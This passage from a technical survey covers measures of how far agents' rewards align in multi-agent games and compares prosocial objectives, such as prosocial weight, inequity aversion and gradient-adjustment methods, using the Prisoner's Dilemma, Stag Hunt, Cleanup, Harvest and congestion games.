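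The split also explains the odd result for the Stag Hunt. In all three games, r equals (V_C − V_D)/(V_C + V_D), where V_C and V_D are the variances of the common and conflicting parts across outcomes. In the Stag Hunt these variances are almost equal, so r is close to zero. The correlation depends only on the relative sizes of the variances, so it doesn't show that the reward from the best outcome for both hunters is in the common part.

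Kalai and Kalai use the split to work out what each player should receive if they can make payments to each other. Each player's share starts as the largest payoff in the common part. They then add the amount the first player can guarantee in the zero-sum part to that player's share and subtract it from the other's. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends this value to games with several players and changing states.

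Sourbut and colleagues offer a quicker way to check whether the players want the same outcome. They compare the highest average payoff the players can reach with the average they would get if each had its favourite outcome at the same time. These are 3 and 5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0 and 1 in Matching Pennies, and both 4 in the Stag Hunt.

### The selfishness level

A measure of alignment can instead start from incentives. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add λ times total welfare to each player's payoff. A game's selfishness level is the smallest λ at which some outcome that maximises total welfare becomes a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium.

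In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation has the highest total reward, 6, and a lone defection has a total of 5. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if 3 + 6λ is at least 5 + 5λ, so the selfishness level is 2. It also equals the defector's gain, 2, divided by the loss in total welfare, 1. A player with λ = 2 gives weight 3 to its own reward and 2 to the other's, so its prosocial weight, the share of the objective given to the other agent's reward, is 0.4.

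The Stag Hunt has a selfishness level of 0, since hunting together is already an equilibrium. Matching Pennies has an infinite level because the players' payoffs always sum to zero. Adding any multiple of that sum to each player's payoff changes nothing, so the game still has no equilibrium without randomising. If the players may randomise, the level drops to 0, because every outcome has the same total. A low level can therefore mean either that cooperation is easy or that it cannot raise the total.

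The measure requires only that one good equilibrium exist. In the Stag Hunt, mutual foraging remains an equilibrium for every λ, because a player who switches to hunting alone loses its own reward of 2 and lowers the total from 4 to 3. Two players who cared only about their combined reward could still get stuck foraging. Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to be optimal, but found that this often makes the level infinite, even in games of pure coordination.

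The level can rise or fall as the group grows. If cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises every other player's by 2, the level falls from 1 with two players to 1/7 with five, because each act of cooperation helps more players. If players instead pay into a fund that doubles the contributions and divides them equally, the level rises from 0.5 with four players to 0.8 with ten, because each contributor gets back a smaller share of what it put in.

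When players choose how much to take from a shared resource, the level can even be infinite. If one player takes slightly more than their share of the total that is best for the group, that player's gain is proportional to the excess, while the group's loss is proportional to the square of the excess. So for any fixed multiple of the loss, the gain is larger when the excess is small enough. The same calculation implies that players would stray only slightly from the optimum if λ were large, so an infinite level doesn't necessarily lead to a disastrous outcome.

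### The self-interest level

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, make a stricter demand. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so agent i ends up with

s Rᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

The self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperating is best for every agent whatever the others do, though at that limit an agent may be indifferent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the other agent cooperates, cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives 5s, so s can be at most 0.6. If the other agent defects, cooperating gives 5(1 − s) and defecting gives 1, so s can be at most 0.8. The level is therefore 0.6, which is equivalent to the prosocial weight of 0.4 that follows from the selfishness level.

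The Stag Hunt here has no self-interest level because it isn't a social dilemma as Willis and colleagues define one. Their definition requires every switch to cooperation to raise the total reward, whatever the others do, and switching to hunting while the other agent forages lowers it. Hunting would be the best reply to a forager only if s were at most one third, which means each agent would value the other's reward at least twice as much as its own. If mutual foraging gave each agent 1 instead of 2, the game would meet the definition and its self-interest level would be two thirds. The selfishness level is 0 in both versions because it doesn't depend on the risk of hunting alone.

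In any qualifying game, the level is at least 1/n, because at 1/n every agent receives an equal share of the total reward and so prefers whatever raises that total. Agents can sometimes keep more of their own rewards by sharing unequally. In a three-player dilemma where each agent's cooperation helps only one particular neighbour, agents can keep 60% of their rewards if they split the rest equally between the other two, but 75% if each gives the rest only to the agent whose choices affect it.

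Nobody can list all the policies in a Markov game and check which are dominant, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate the self-interest level by training agents. They start with one agent, add more until the game is full, and train each on its own reward with PPO. The agents usually learn to act selfishly. The researchers then lower s in steps, continuing to train the same agents, and look for the largest s at which the total reward is not statistically worse than the best they observe. They start from selfish agents to make the test deliberately hard. If even these agents become cooperative, selfish behaviour is probably no longer stable.

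In the seven-player version of Harvest, groups of up to four agents kept the apples growing, but larger groups stripped the orchard. The mean total rose from 295 to 540 as s fell from 0.33 to 0.29, so the estimate lies between those two values of s. In Cleanup, it lies between 0.25 and 0.29. In a group of seven, an agent with s = 0.29 gives its own apple 2.5 times the weight of any one other agent's apple, and an agent with s = 0.25 gives it twice the weight. Both games require far more concern for others than people usually mean by "roughly aligned", though neither requires agents to value everyone equally.

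These estimates depend on the learning algorithm as well as the game, and each comes from five training runs. Agents that had learned alone, and so had no selfish habits toward others, also came to cooperate at a somewhat higher s, though more slowly. In Harvest, seven agents never harvested as much as one agent alone, even when they shared everything equally.

In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, low rewards came from a training failure that looked like a conflict of interest. Sharing rewards did not raise the total, although the game resembles a social dilemma in that red mushrooms reward only the eater and green ones reward everyone. Eating a mushroom makes more of its colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when others eat the new growth. Selfish agents would therefore mostly do well to choose green, but PPO usually failed to learn this when it trained a full group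 from the start.

### Which measure matters for which use

| Measure | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Matching Pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff correlation | −0.69 | −0.03 | −1 |
| Common part's share of the variance | 15% | 49% | 0% |
| Selfishness level | 2 | 0 | infinite (0 if players randomise) |
| Self-interest level | 0.6 | none | none |

When an agent uses another's rewards as evidence, the relevant measure is how their rewards correlate across the options they choose between, rather than across the outcomes of their joint play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players' rewards have a correlation of −0.69 across outcomes, but each player gets a higher reward by defecting, whatever the other does.

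For cooperation, incentives at equilibrium matter more than overall correlation. The game with a correlation of 0.88 has a selfishness level of 1, while the Stag Hunt has a level of 0 despite a correlation near zero. The selfishness level is enough if the agents can coordinate on a good equilibrium. If they must find it by learning independently, the self-interest level is safer to use where it exists, and the Stag Hunt needs a separate check of how likely the agents are to start hunting.

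All the measures in the table describe the game and give a single value for both players. But the players may behave differently, as when one always cooperates and the other always defects. A proposal in the LessWrong discussion *how can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form* therefore scores how much one player's choice benefits the other, relative to the best and worst choices it could have made. Against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gets the lowest score and a cooperator the highest. This score is useful for judging behaviour, but a player can get a high score by accident, without any agreement between the reward functions.

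### Rewards have no common unit

The selfishness level, the self-interest level and the split into two parts all add or subtract different agents' rewards, so those rewards need a common unit. The red forager needed one too when it added the blue forager's reward to its own. Sourbut and colleagues start from the standard result that two utility functions express the same preferences exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Multiplying an agent's rewards by ten, for example, doesn't change its best choices.

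Multiplying the second player's rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma by ten leaves the correlation at −0.69 but changes which outcome has the highest total. Mutual cooperation now totals 33, while the outcome in which the first player cooperates and the second defects totals 50, so the supposed social optimum is for the first player to be exploited. The first player could gain only 1 by defecting, which would lower the total by 39, so the selfishness level drops from 2 to about 0.03. By this measure, the conflict has almost disappeared, although neither player's preferences have changed.

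Suppose the red and blue foragers must choose one of three plans for the season. They might pick the plan with the largest sum of returns, the largest minimum return, or the largest Nash welfare, which is the geometric mean of the returns (for two agents, the square root of their product). The lower half of the table shows the same plans with the blue forager's rewards multiplied by ten.

| Plan | Red | Blue | Sum | Minimum | Nash welfare |
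|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | **12** | 2 | 4.5 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 11 | 4 | **5.3** |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | **5** | 5.0 |
| A, blue × 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | **10** | 14.1 |
| B, blue × 10 | 7 | 40 | 47 | 7 | **16.7** |
| C, blue × 10 | 5 | 50 | **55** | 5 | 15.8 |

The sum switches from plan A to plan C, and the minimum switches from C to A. Nash welfare still selects B, because multiplying one agent's returns by ten multiplies the product by ten under every plan. Nash welfare also falls to zero if either agent gets nothing, however much the other gets.

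However, Nash welfare depends on where zero is. If the blue forager's original returns were all 10 higher, the products would be 120, 98 and 75, and plan A would have the highest product. Adding a constant to an agent's returns doesn't change which plan has the highest sum. Choosing by sum therefore requires a common unit but no common zero. Nash welfare requires a meaningful zero for each agent but no common unit, and choosing by the minimum requires both a common unit and a common zero.

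### An objective based on log payoffs

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, build this idea into each agent's objective. Their fair altruistic utility for agent i is

log Rᵢ + μ Σⱼ≠ᵢ log Rⱼ

where μ is between 0 and 1. Because of the logarithms, a 10% gain counts the same whether an agent starts with 5 or 500. When μ = 1, every agent maximises the sum of the logs, which is the same as maximising Nash welfare. In a Markov game, Xu and colleagues replace the payoffs with expected returns. In training, this divides the effect of an action on each agent by that agent's expected return, so those who have little count for more.

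Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S the cooperator's payoff in that case. If T is larger than R, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when μ reaches

(log T − log R) / (log R − log S)

All payoffs must be positive, but the Prisoner's Dilemma here has S = 0, so a constant has to be added to every payoff. Adding 1 gives a threshold of 0.29, and adding 10 gives 0.55. As the constant grows, the threshold approaches two thirds, which is the value the same formula gives without logs. How altruistic the players must be therefore depends on a constant that doesn't affect their preferences.

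Xu and colleagues tested the objective in Cleanup with seven agents. With μ = 1, the group ate about 120 apples per episode. When all agents maximised the plain sum, the group ate about 40 and divided them much less evenly, with only two agents harvesting. The plain sum rewards exactly the total number of apples, so this poor result must be a failure of learning, not of the objective. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents received so much reward for others' actions that they could not tell what their own actions achieved. The agents that Guo and colleagues trained with a common reward did learn to keep the river clean, and Xu and colleagues used very short episodes of 100 steps.

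Among groups trained with different values of μ, those with μ = 0.7 had the best total and those with μ = 1 had the worst. This fits the explanation that some weight on an agent's own reward helps it learn. The experiment provides little evidence about agents whose rewards are in different units, since every agent got the same reward for an apple.

### Whether to assume that rewards are comparable

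In many systems a common unit is a reasonable assumption. Rewards may represent apples, money or minutes of delay, or one designer may have written all the reward functions with their relative importance in mind. Willis and colleagues state that their method requires a currency that all players value equally. Without any way to compare their rewards, the foragers could reject a plan only if another were at least as good for both and better for one, which rules out none of A, B and C.

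The objection is that behaviour alone can't reveal the unit in which an agent's reward is measured. Engineers often rescale rewards to make training more stable, and the resulting numbers don't show whose needs are greater. In a game where Willis and colleagues triple one player's payoffs, the smallest transfers that make cooperation dominant leave both players with the same final reward. Whether this is unfair to the player with the tripled payoffs depends on whether the tripling reflects a real difference between the players or only a change of unit.

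Normalising the rewards doesn't avoid the judgement. If each forager's worst plan counts as 0 and its best as 1, plan B has the highest sum. Now add a plan D that gives the red forager 0 and the blue forager 2. Nobody would choose it, because it is worse than B and C for both foragers. But it widens the range of the red forager's rewards, and that gives plan C the highest sum. Normalising also gives an agent with almost nothing at stake the same influence as one whose survival depends on the choice.

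If agents report their own rewards, the rule also determines which lies benefit them. Under the sum, the blue forager can get its favourite, plan C, by multiplying its reports by ten. Under Nash welfare, multiplying its reports doesn't change the outcome, but it can get plan C by reporting each reward as 2 lower than it is.

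## Making other agents' rewards part of one's own objective

Once agents have a common unit for their rewards, one agent can include another's reward in its own objective. Most researchers do this with one of three formulas, which produce different behaviour even in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Prosocial weight, social value orientation and inequity aversion

The simplest formula gives the other agent's reward a share α of the objective, called the prosocial weight:

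Uᵢ = (1 − α) Rᵢ + α Rⱼ

An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 0.5 values both rewards equally, and one with α = 1 values only the other's reward. In larger groups, the average reward of the other agents usually replaces Rⱼ. An agent with a positive α wants the other to have more, however much the other already has.

Social value orientation instead describes the division of reward that an agent prefers. McKee and colleagues express a division as an angle, θ = arctan(r̄/rᵢ), where rᵢ is the agent's own reward and r̄ is the others' average. The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets as much as the others, and 90° if the others get everything. The agent has a target angle θ* and loses reward in proportion to its distance from it:

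Uᵢ = rᵢ − w |θ* − θ|

An agent with a target of 45° dislikes being ahead as much as being behind. Doubling everyone's rewards doesn't change the angle, but multiplying only the others' rewards by ten turns an equal division from 45° into 84°, so this formula also requires rewards to be in a common unit.

Inequity aversion treats being ahead and being behind differently. Hughes and colleagues take the formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. For N agents it is

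Uᵢ = rᵢ − [a/(N − 1)] Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [b/(N − 1)] Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The weight a, which the researchers loosely call envy, applies when an agent earns less than others, and b, which they call guilt, applies when it earns more. With two agents, the formula becomes (1 − b)rᵢ + b rⱼ when the agent is ahead and (1 + a)rᵢ − a rⱼ when it is behind. Its prosocial weight is therefore b when it is ahead and −a, a negative weight, when it is behind. An agent with envy will give up some of its own reward to reduce the reward of an agent ahead of it.

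Hughes and colleagues tested the effects of guilt and envy in small games with two players in separate rooms. In one game, a player could press a button to send its uneaten apples to the other. In another, the player with fewer apples could press a button to destroy the other's. Selfish agents pressed neither button, since they had no reason to. Agents with guilt gave apples away even though this could only lower their own reward, and agents with envy destroyed the richer player's apples for no gain in apples.

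### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Matching Pennies

The table shows what each outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma is worth to a player under the three formulas. P is the penalty for being 45° from the target angle.

| Own choice, other's choice | Prosocial weight α | Target angle of 45° | Inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| cooperate, defect | 5α | −P | −5a |
| defect, cooperate | 5 − 5α | 5 − P | 5 − 5b |
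| defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The prosocial weight α is 1 minus s, the share an agent keeps in the self-interest level calculation, so the same limits apply. Cooperating with a cooperator is better when α is above 0.4, and cooperating with a defector is better when α is above 0.2. Cooperation is therefore better whatever the other agent does when α is above 0.4, and defection is always better when α is below 0.2.

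When α is between 0.2 and 0.4, a player prefers to do the opposite of what the other does. At α = 0.3, defecting against a cooperator is worth 3.5, compared with 3 for cooperating, and cooperating against a defector is worth 1.5, compared with 1 for defecting. If both players have weights in this range, the game has two equilibria without randomising, and in each, one player cooperates and the other defects. Moderate concern on both sides therefore raises the total reward from 2 to 5, but the defector gets all 5.

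The other two formulas never make a player cooperate with a defector, because that would lower the player's own reward and increase inequality. They make it cooperate with a cooperator if P is above 2 or b is above 0.4. The Prisoner's Dilemma then becomes a kind of Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. A player using either formula is protected from a partner that always defects, but two such players can still get stuck defecting. Envy makes that more likely, because it makes being the only cooperator even worse.

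In a zero-sum game, the other player's reward is the negative of one's own, so the prosocial objective becomes (1 − α)Rᵢ − αRᵢ = (1 − 2α)Rᵢ. When α = 1/2, this objective is always zero and the player has no reason to prefer one choice to another, and when α is larger, the player tries to minimize its own reward.

The same factor, 1 − 2α, appears in every two-player game. If C is the common part of the rewards and D the conflicting part, the prosocial objective is C + (1 − 2α)D. Raising α leaves C unchanged and shrinks the contribution of D, until only C remains at α = 0.5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does once the incentive to defect from D, (1 − 2α) × 2.5, is less than 0.5, which again gives a threshold of α = 0.4.

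### One prosocial agent in a Stag Hunt

The Stag Hunt is a better setting for a lone altruist because the partner also wants to hunt, provided it can count on company. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, calculated how a prosocial weight changes the confidence a player needs. Let h be the reward for hunting together, m for foraging together, c for foraging while the other hunts, and g for hunting alone. A player should hunt if it believes the other will hunt with a probability of at least

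p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c)

With the rewards used here (h = 4, c = 3, m = 2, g = 0), a player needs the probability that its partner hunts to be at least (2 − 3α)/3 before hunting is worthwhile. This is two thirds for a selfish player (α = 0) and one sixth for a player with α = 0.5. Hunting is the better choice whatever the partner does only when α reaches (m − g)/(c − g), which is two thirds in this game.

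Peysakhovich and Lerer used these thresholds to prove a theorem about learners that form beliefs from their partner's actions and choose the best reply. Raising either player's prosocial weight enlarges the set of starting beliefs that lead both to hunt. With a large enough weight, a single prosocial player is enough to lead both to hunt from any starting beliefs.

One prosocial player can be enough to get both players hunting. For example, a selfish player and a player with α = 0.5 each start with a belief of 0.5 that the other will hunt. After every round, each belief moves a tenth of the way toward 1 if the partner hunted, or toward 0 if it foraged. The prosocial player hunts from the start and the selfish one forages. After four rounds, the selfish player's belief has risen to 0.67, just over its threshold, so it starts hunting too. The prosocial player's belief has fallen to 0.33, still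 well above its threshold of one sixth, so it keeps hunting. Two selfish players with the same starting beliefs would forage forever.

The prosocial player earns nothing in those four rounds, but then earns 4 per round instead of 2. If its partner never learned to hunt, it would earn nothing for eleven rounds before giving up. A player with α above two thirds would never give up. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore advise being selfish with partners that don't adapt.

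In the matrix experiments, joint hunting gave a reward of 2 and foraging always gave 1, while the reward for hunting alone varied. The agents learned by policy gradient, which directly adjusts a policy to increase its expected reward. Making one of two agents prosocial, with α = 0.5, helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though neither ensured a good outcome. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply at this weight, because when foraging gives the same reward whatever the partner does, hunting becomes the better choice against any partner only at α = 1. A weight of 0.5 still halves p*, the required confidence that the partner will hunt. If hunting alone gives a reward of −2, for example, p* falls from three quarters to three eighths.

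One agent has less influence in a larger group. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a network, where each chose one action and played it against all its neighbours. On a star network, with one agent in the centre and the others connected only to it, a prosocial centre greatly raised the chance that everyone would hunt. In a fully connected network, a single prosocial agent had little effect. This may be because each outer agent in a star meets only hunters if the centre always hunts. In a fully connected group of five, an agent with one neighbour that always hunts and three that hunt half the time meets hunters in 62.5% of its games, which is still below the threshold at which a selfish agent would prefer to hunt, given the rewards used here.

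They also tested a weak-link game, in which five players each choose an effort e from 0 to 5 and receive A × (lowest effort in the group) − e. Even with a large multiplier A and five prosocial players, the group coordinated poorly. If everyone else makes no effort, a player who tries harder lowers its own reward and helps nobody, so caring about the others gives it no reason to try. Suppose A = 2 and players choose only between no effort and full effort. Full effort is worthwhile for a selfish player only if each of the other four is at least 84% likely to make it, assuming they decide independently. For a player who gives half its weight to the others' average reward, the threshold is still 71%.

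In two-player video games with similar incentives, prosocial agents again tended to do better, but whether one prosocial agent was enough depended on what happened during exploration. In a game about letting plants ripen, agents that moved at random often picked a ripe plant by accident, which rewarded both players, so one prosocial agent was enough to help. In another game, a stag chased the nearest agent and hurt any agent that met it alone. Agents exploring at random rarely reached it together, so a single prosocial agent also learned to stay away. Making both agents prosocial worked better there, because each then had a reason to keep the other from facing the stag alone.

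### Guilt and envy in Cleanup and Harvest

In a Markov game, agents receive their rewards at different times. Comparing rewards at each step would make an agent that has just eaten an apple look rich and everyone else look poor. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade. Each agent's total e updates at every step as

eⱼ ← γλ eⱼ + rⱼ

where γ is the discount factor and λ is a further constant that controls how fast old rewards fade. The totals replace the rewards in the two inequity terms. Since an apple affects the comparison for many steps, even a small weight can have a large effect. If γλ were 0.95, one apple would add up to 20 over time. The best weights that Hughes and colleagues found were a = 5 and b = 0.05.

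The experiments used groups of five agents and tested guilt and envy separately. Guilt helped mainly in Cleanup, where two agents in a group learned to clean the river consistently. The collective return, the sum of all agents' environmental rewards, rose well above that of selfish groups. An agent in the orchard can reduce its guilt fastest by cleaning, which makes apples grow for others while it eats none. In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, because it varied with the changing pattern of apples and gave agents little information about which apples to leave.

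Envy, by contrast, helped in Harvest but not in Cleanup. Fining an agent in Cleanup's orchard doesn't make river cleaning any more rewarding. In Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing. It fined agents while they were eating too much, and they learned to hold back. With a = 5 in a group of five, closing a gap of 10 apples with one other agent adds 12.5 to the envious agent's reward, while firing the beam subtracts 1. The fines destroyed a lot of reward, so the number of apples eaten rose much more than the collective return.

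In both results, the benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal. Without a delay, the inequity terms penalise selfish behaviour as soon as it is rewarded, long before its damage appears. The effect of the delay supports their view that inequity aversion works partly by helping agents connect actions with their consequences, as well as by changing what they value.

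However, Hughes and colleagues describe their agents with guilt as "quite exploitable", because cooperation required nearly the whole group to have guilt. Their simplified model of the short-term rewards partly explains this. A defector is further ahead of the average when more of the others cooperate, so its guilt grows with the number of cooperators. When there are few cooperators, guilt is too weak to make another agent join them. Selfish agents have no guilt and can leave the cleaning to the rest.

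### Altruism combined with fairness

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine concern for the other's reward with a preference for equality. For two agents with positive rewards, their objective is

Uᵢ = [(1 − α) Rᵢ^ρ + α Rⱼ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With ρ = 1, this is the ordinary prosocial objective. As ρ falls, unequal rewards are worth less. If α = 0.5, rewards of 8 and 2 are worth 5 when ρ = 1, 4.2 when ρ = 0.2, and 4, their geometric mean, as ρ approaches 0. As ρ goes to minus infinity, the value approaches 2, the smaller reward. Equal rewards of 5 are always worth 5. Wei and colleagues apply the formula to the returns that follow each step, so their agents respond to future inequality, whereas Hughes and colleagues' agents respond to past inequality.

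Pairs of agents were trained in a harder version of Cleanup, in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. The combined objective used α = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2.

| Objective | Total reward per step | Runs in which both agents cleaned (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 9 |
| Average of both rewards | 0.18 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 2 |
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0 |

Agents that maximised the average reward did nearly as much cleaning in total, but one agent always did all of it. Sharing the work was more efficient. With the standard cleaning beam, both agents cleaned in six of the ten runs under the combined objective.

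Wei and colleagues then varied the two parameters separately. In Cleanup, raising α increased cleaning, while lowering ρ divided the work and the apples more evenly, with little change in the total amount of cleaning. When α was very high, one agent got most of the apples and another did most of the work. In Harvest, altruism prevented the agents from stripping the orchard, and fairness made little difference because rewards were already nearly equal. The comparison with other methods in Harvest used only one random seed, so the Cleanup results are stronger evidence.

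### Adjusting gradients instead of fixing a weight

All these methods require a designer to choose weights in advance, and weights that work well in one game may work badly in another. Two newer methods use gradients, the directions in which a small change to an agent's policy most increases an objective. An agent can calculate one gradient for its own reward and another for the group's, and combine them differently at each step of training.

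Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, call their method Altruistic Gradient Adjustment, or AgA. They work with losses, which are negative rewards, so each update moves against the gradient. Let ξ contain each agent's gradient for its own loss and ξ_c each agent's gradient for the group's. AgA replaces them with

ξ_c + λ (ξ + H_cᵀ ξ_c)

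where H_c is the matrix of second derivatives of the group's loss. The last term, h = H_cᵀξ_c, leads toward points where the group's loss is flat. Such points include the best outcomes, but also the worst ones, from which the agents should move away. AgA therefore chooses the sign of λ at each step so that

λ ⟨ξ_c, h⟩ (⟨ξ, h⟩ + ‖h‖²) ≥ 0

where the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when two directions broadly agree. Li and colleagues prove that, close to a flat point, this rule turns the update toward it if it is a stable optimum and away from it if it is unstable. A negative λ also reverses the individual term, so an agent may briefly have to act against its own reward to leave a bad point.

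In a two-player public goods game with a maximum total reward of 3, AgA reached 2.90. Agents trained on the total reward reached 2.81, and selfish agents reached 2.32. In Cleanup with five agents, AgA's group reward averaged 105, about 56% more than under the next best method. AgA also had the highest total in Harvest. In a StarCraft battle where each of ten units received a reward for the damage it did itself, the AgA team won 93% of its games, more than any other method. Each update took 2.74 times as long as in ordinary training in the public goods game, but AgA needed about a third as many updates.

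The designer still has to choose the size of λ. Li and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1000 and found 100 worked best. In Cleanup and Harvest, they added an equality term to the group objective used by AgA and one of the baselines, so that term may account for part of AgA's lead over the other baselines.

Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, look directly at whether the two gradients conflict. Their method, FCGrad, works with rewards, so updates follow the gradient. Let g_ind be an agent's gradient for its own return and g_col its gradient for the group's average return. If their inner product is zero or positive, the agent uses a weighted average, (1 − β)g_ind + βg_col. If it is negative, improving one return would lower the other, and the agent compares their current values. When its own return is no higher than the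 group average, it uses

g_ind − [⟨g_ind, g_col⟩ / ‖g_col‖²] g_col

An agent whose return is below average removes the part of its own gradient that would harm the group, while an agent whose return is above average removes the part of the group's gradient that would harm itself. For example, if the agent's gradient is g_ind = (3, −1) and the group's is g_col = (0, 1), they conflict in the second component. An agent below the average then moves in the direction (3, 0), which raises its own return and, for a small enough step, leaves the group's return unchanged.

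Kim and Sycara prove that a small enough update of this kind lowers neither return. They also prove that the gap between an agent's return and the average shrinks to zero, as long as conflicts keep occurring while the gap remains. They acknowledge that this may not hold in practice. The first proof covers only an agent's own update, so when all agents learn at once, another agent's update can still lower its return. Comparing an agent's return with the average also assumes that all returns are measured in the same unit.

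One test of FCGrad used a version of Coins where 15 of every 16 coins were green, so the green agent would earn far more if each agent collected only its own colour. Training on the group's return gave the green agent far more reward than the red one, while training on individual returns favoured the red agent. With FCGrad, the two earned almost the same because the green agent left some coins for the red one. This reduces the group's total reward, because when the red agent takes a green coin, it gains 1 and the green agent loses 2.

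In Cleanup, where two of the four agents started near the waste and two near the apples, FCGrad matched the average return of training on the group's reward and gave the worst-off agent a higher return. AgA learned poorly in this version, though it had succeeded in Li and colleagues' experiments. Each method did best in its inventors' own tests, and the video game results come from only three or four training runs each. FCGrad also still needs a weight, β, which was 0.5 in Coins, 0.7 in Cleanup and 0.8 in Harvest.

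### Noisy rewards and neglected tasks

Adding other agents' rewards to the objective makes the learning signal noisier. If an agent maximises the sum of n agents' rewards, and each reward varies independently with variance v for reasons the agent can't influence, the variance of the sum is nv. The agent therefore needs n times as many episodes to detect the effect of an action that changes only its own reward. Wei and colleagues attribute the slow learning of their agents to this problem, and Hughes and colleagues point out that it grows with the number of agents.

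The noise matters less for the actions that altruism is meant to encourage. If an action raises the reward of all n agents by the same amount, its effect on the sum is n times as large as its effect on one agent's reward, and the agent needs 1/n as many episodes to detect it from the sum. Cleaning the river is closer to this case than eating an apple is. Giving others less weight than oneself is a compromise, and in the Cleanup experiments of Xu and colleagues, a weight of 0.7 on the others' log returns did better than a weight of 1.

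Agents can also neglect their own task. Suppose two agents with α = 0.6 find a berry that is worth 1 to whichever of them eats it. Each values eating it at 0.4 and leaving it for the other at 0.6, so both leave it. McKee and colleagues observed a related problem in groups where every agent had a target angle of 90° and thus wanted all the reward to go to others. In their version of Harvest, these groups had a collective return of 1,553, compared with 588 for selfish groups. But their equality score, which is 1 when all agents earn the same, was only 0.29, compared with 0.90 for selfish groups. A few agents collected nearly all the apples, while most had stopped collecting for themselves and had not learned the basic task, which the high collective return did not reveal.

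One response is to limit α, the weight an agent places on others' rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that, with two agents, an agent with α of at most 0.5 gives up some of its own reward only if the total rises. With n agents, if α is the weight on the others' average reward, the corresponding limit is (n − 1)/n, at which the agent values everyone equally. A preference for equality also helps, as in the experiments of Wei and colleagues. Groups whose members had different target angles often avoided the problem too. Even with these measures, it is still necessary to check each agent's reward as well as the total.

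### When altruism makes congestion worse

Research on traffic raises a more fundamental objection, because it applies even to agents with nothing left to learn. In a congestion game, each player chooses one or more resources, such as roads, and the cost of using a resource depends on how many players use it. Computer scientists measure the harm from selfishness by the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost.

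Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, study players who minimise a mixture of their own cost and everyone's. In terms of a weight α on the sum of the other players' costs and 1 − α on one's own, the worst equilibrium in games with linear delays can cost as much as

(5 − α)/(2 − α)

times the optimum. This is 2.5 for selfish players and rises to 3 at α = 0.5, where players value everyone equally.

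Their cost-sharing example shows how altruism can keep a bad arrangement stable. Ten players can use a facility that costs 1 or another that costs 20, and the users of each divide its cost equally. If all ten use the expensive one, each pays 2. A selfish player would switch to the cheap facility and pay 1. If each player instead gives the others' costs half the weight of its own, switching still saves the player 1, but the other nine have to pay 2 more in total, which the player counts as 1. The player therefore gains nothing by switching, and the group keeps paying 20 when it could pay 1. If everyone were selfish, all ten would stay at the expensive facility only if it cost at most 10.

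All ten would gain by moving together, so this is the same failure as mutual foraging in the Stag Hunt. Altruism can improve the best equilibrium while making the worst one worse. Chen and colleagues prove that, with linear delays, total delay in the best equilibrium is at most 2(1 − α) times the optimum, so at α = 0.5 an optimal outcome is always an equilibrium. In games where everyone has the same options and picks a single resource, altruism improves even the worst equilibrium. If randomised choices are excluded, the bound on its total delay falls from 4/3 to 1 times the optimum as altruism increases. All these figures describe the worst game of each kind and are a poor guide to a typical one.

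Altruism can make the overall outcome worse when only some players are altruistic. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studies traffic with very many drivers, each with a negligible effect on the total. If all drivers are altruistic, the equilibrium minimizes total delay. If half are altruistic and the rest selfish, total delay can be up to 1.5 times what it would be if everyone were selfish, even when delays grow only linearly with traffic.

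Suppose crossing a bridge takes 2 hours multiplied by the share of all drivers who use it. Half the drivers can take the bridge or a long road of just under 2 hours, and the other half can take the bridge or a 1-hour ferry. If everyone is selfish, the first half take the bridge and the second half take the ferry, so every journey lasts 1 hour. If the first half are altruistic instead, each of them counts their own hour on the bridge plus the total delay they cause others, which is another hour. That makes 2 hours, so they prefer the long road. As they leave the bridge, selfish drivers switch to it from the ferry until crossing takes an hour again. The altruists now travel for almost 2 hours, and nobody's journey is shorter.

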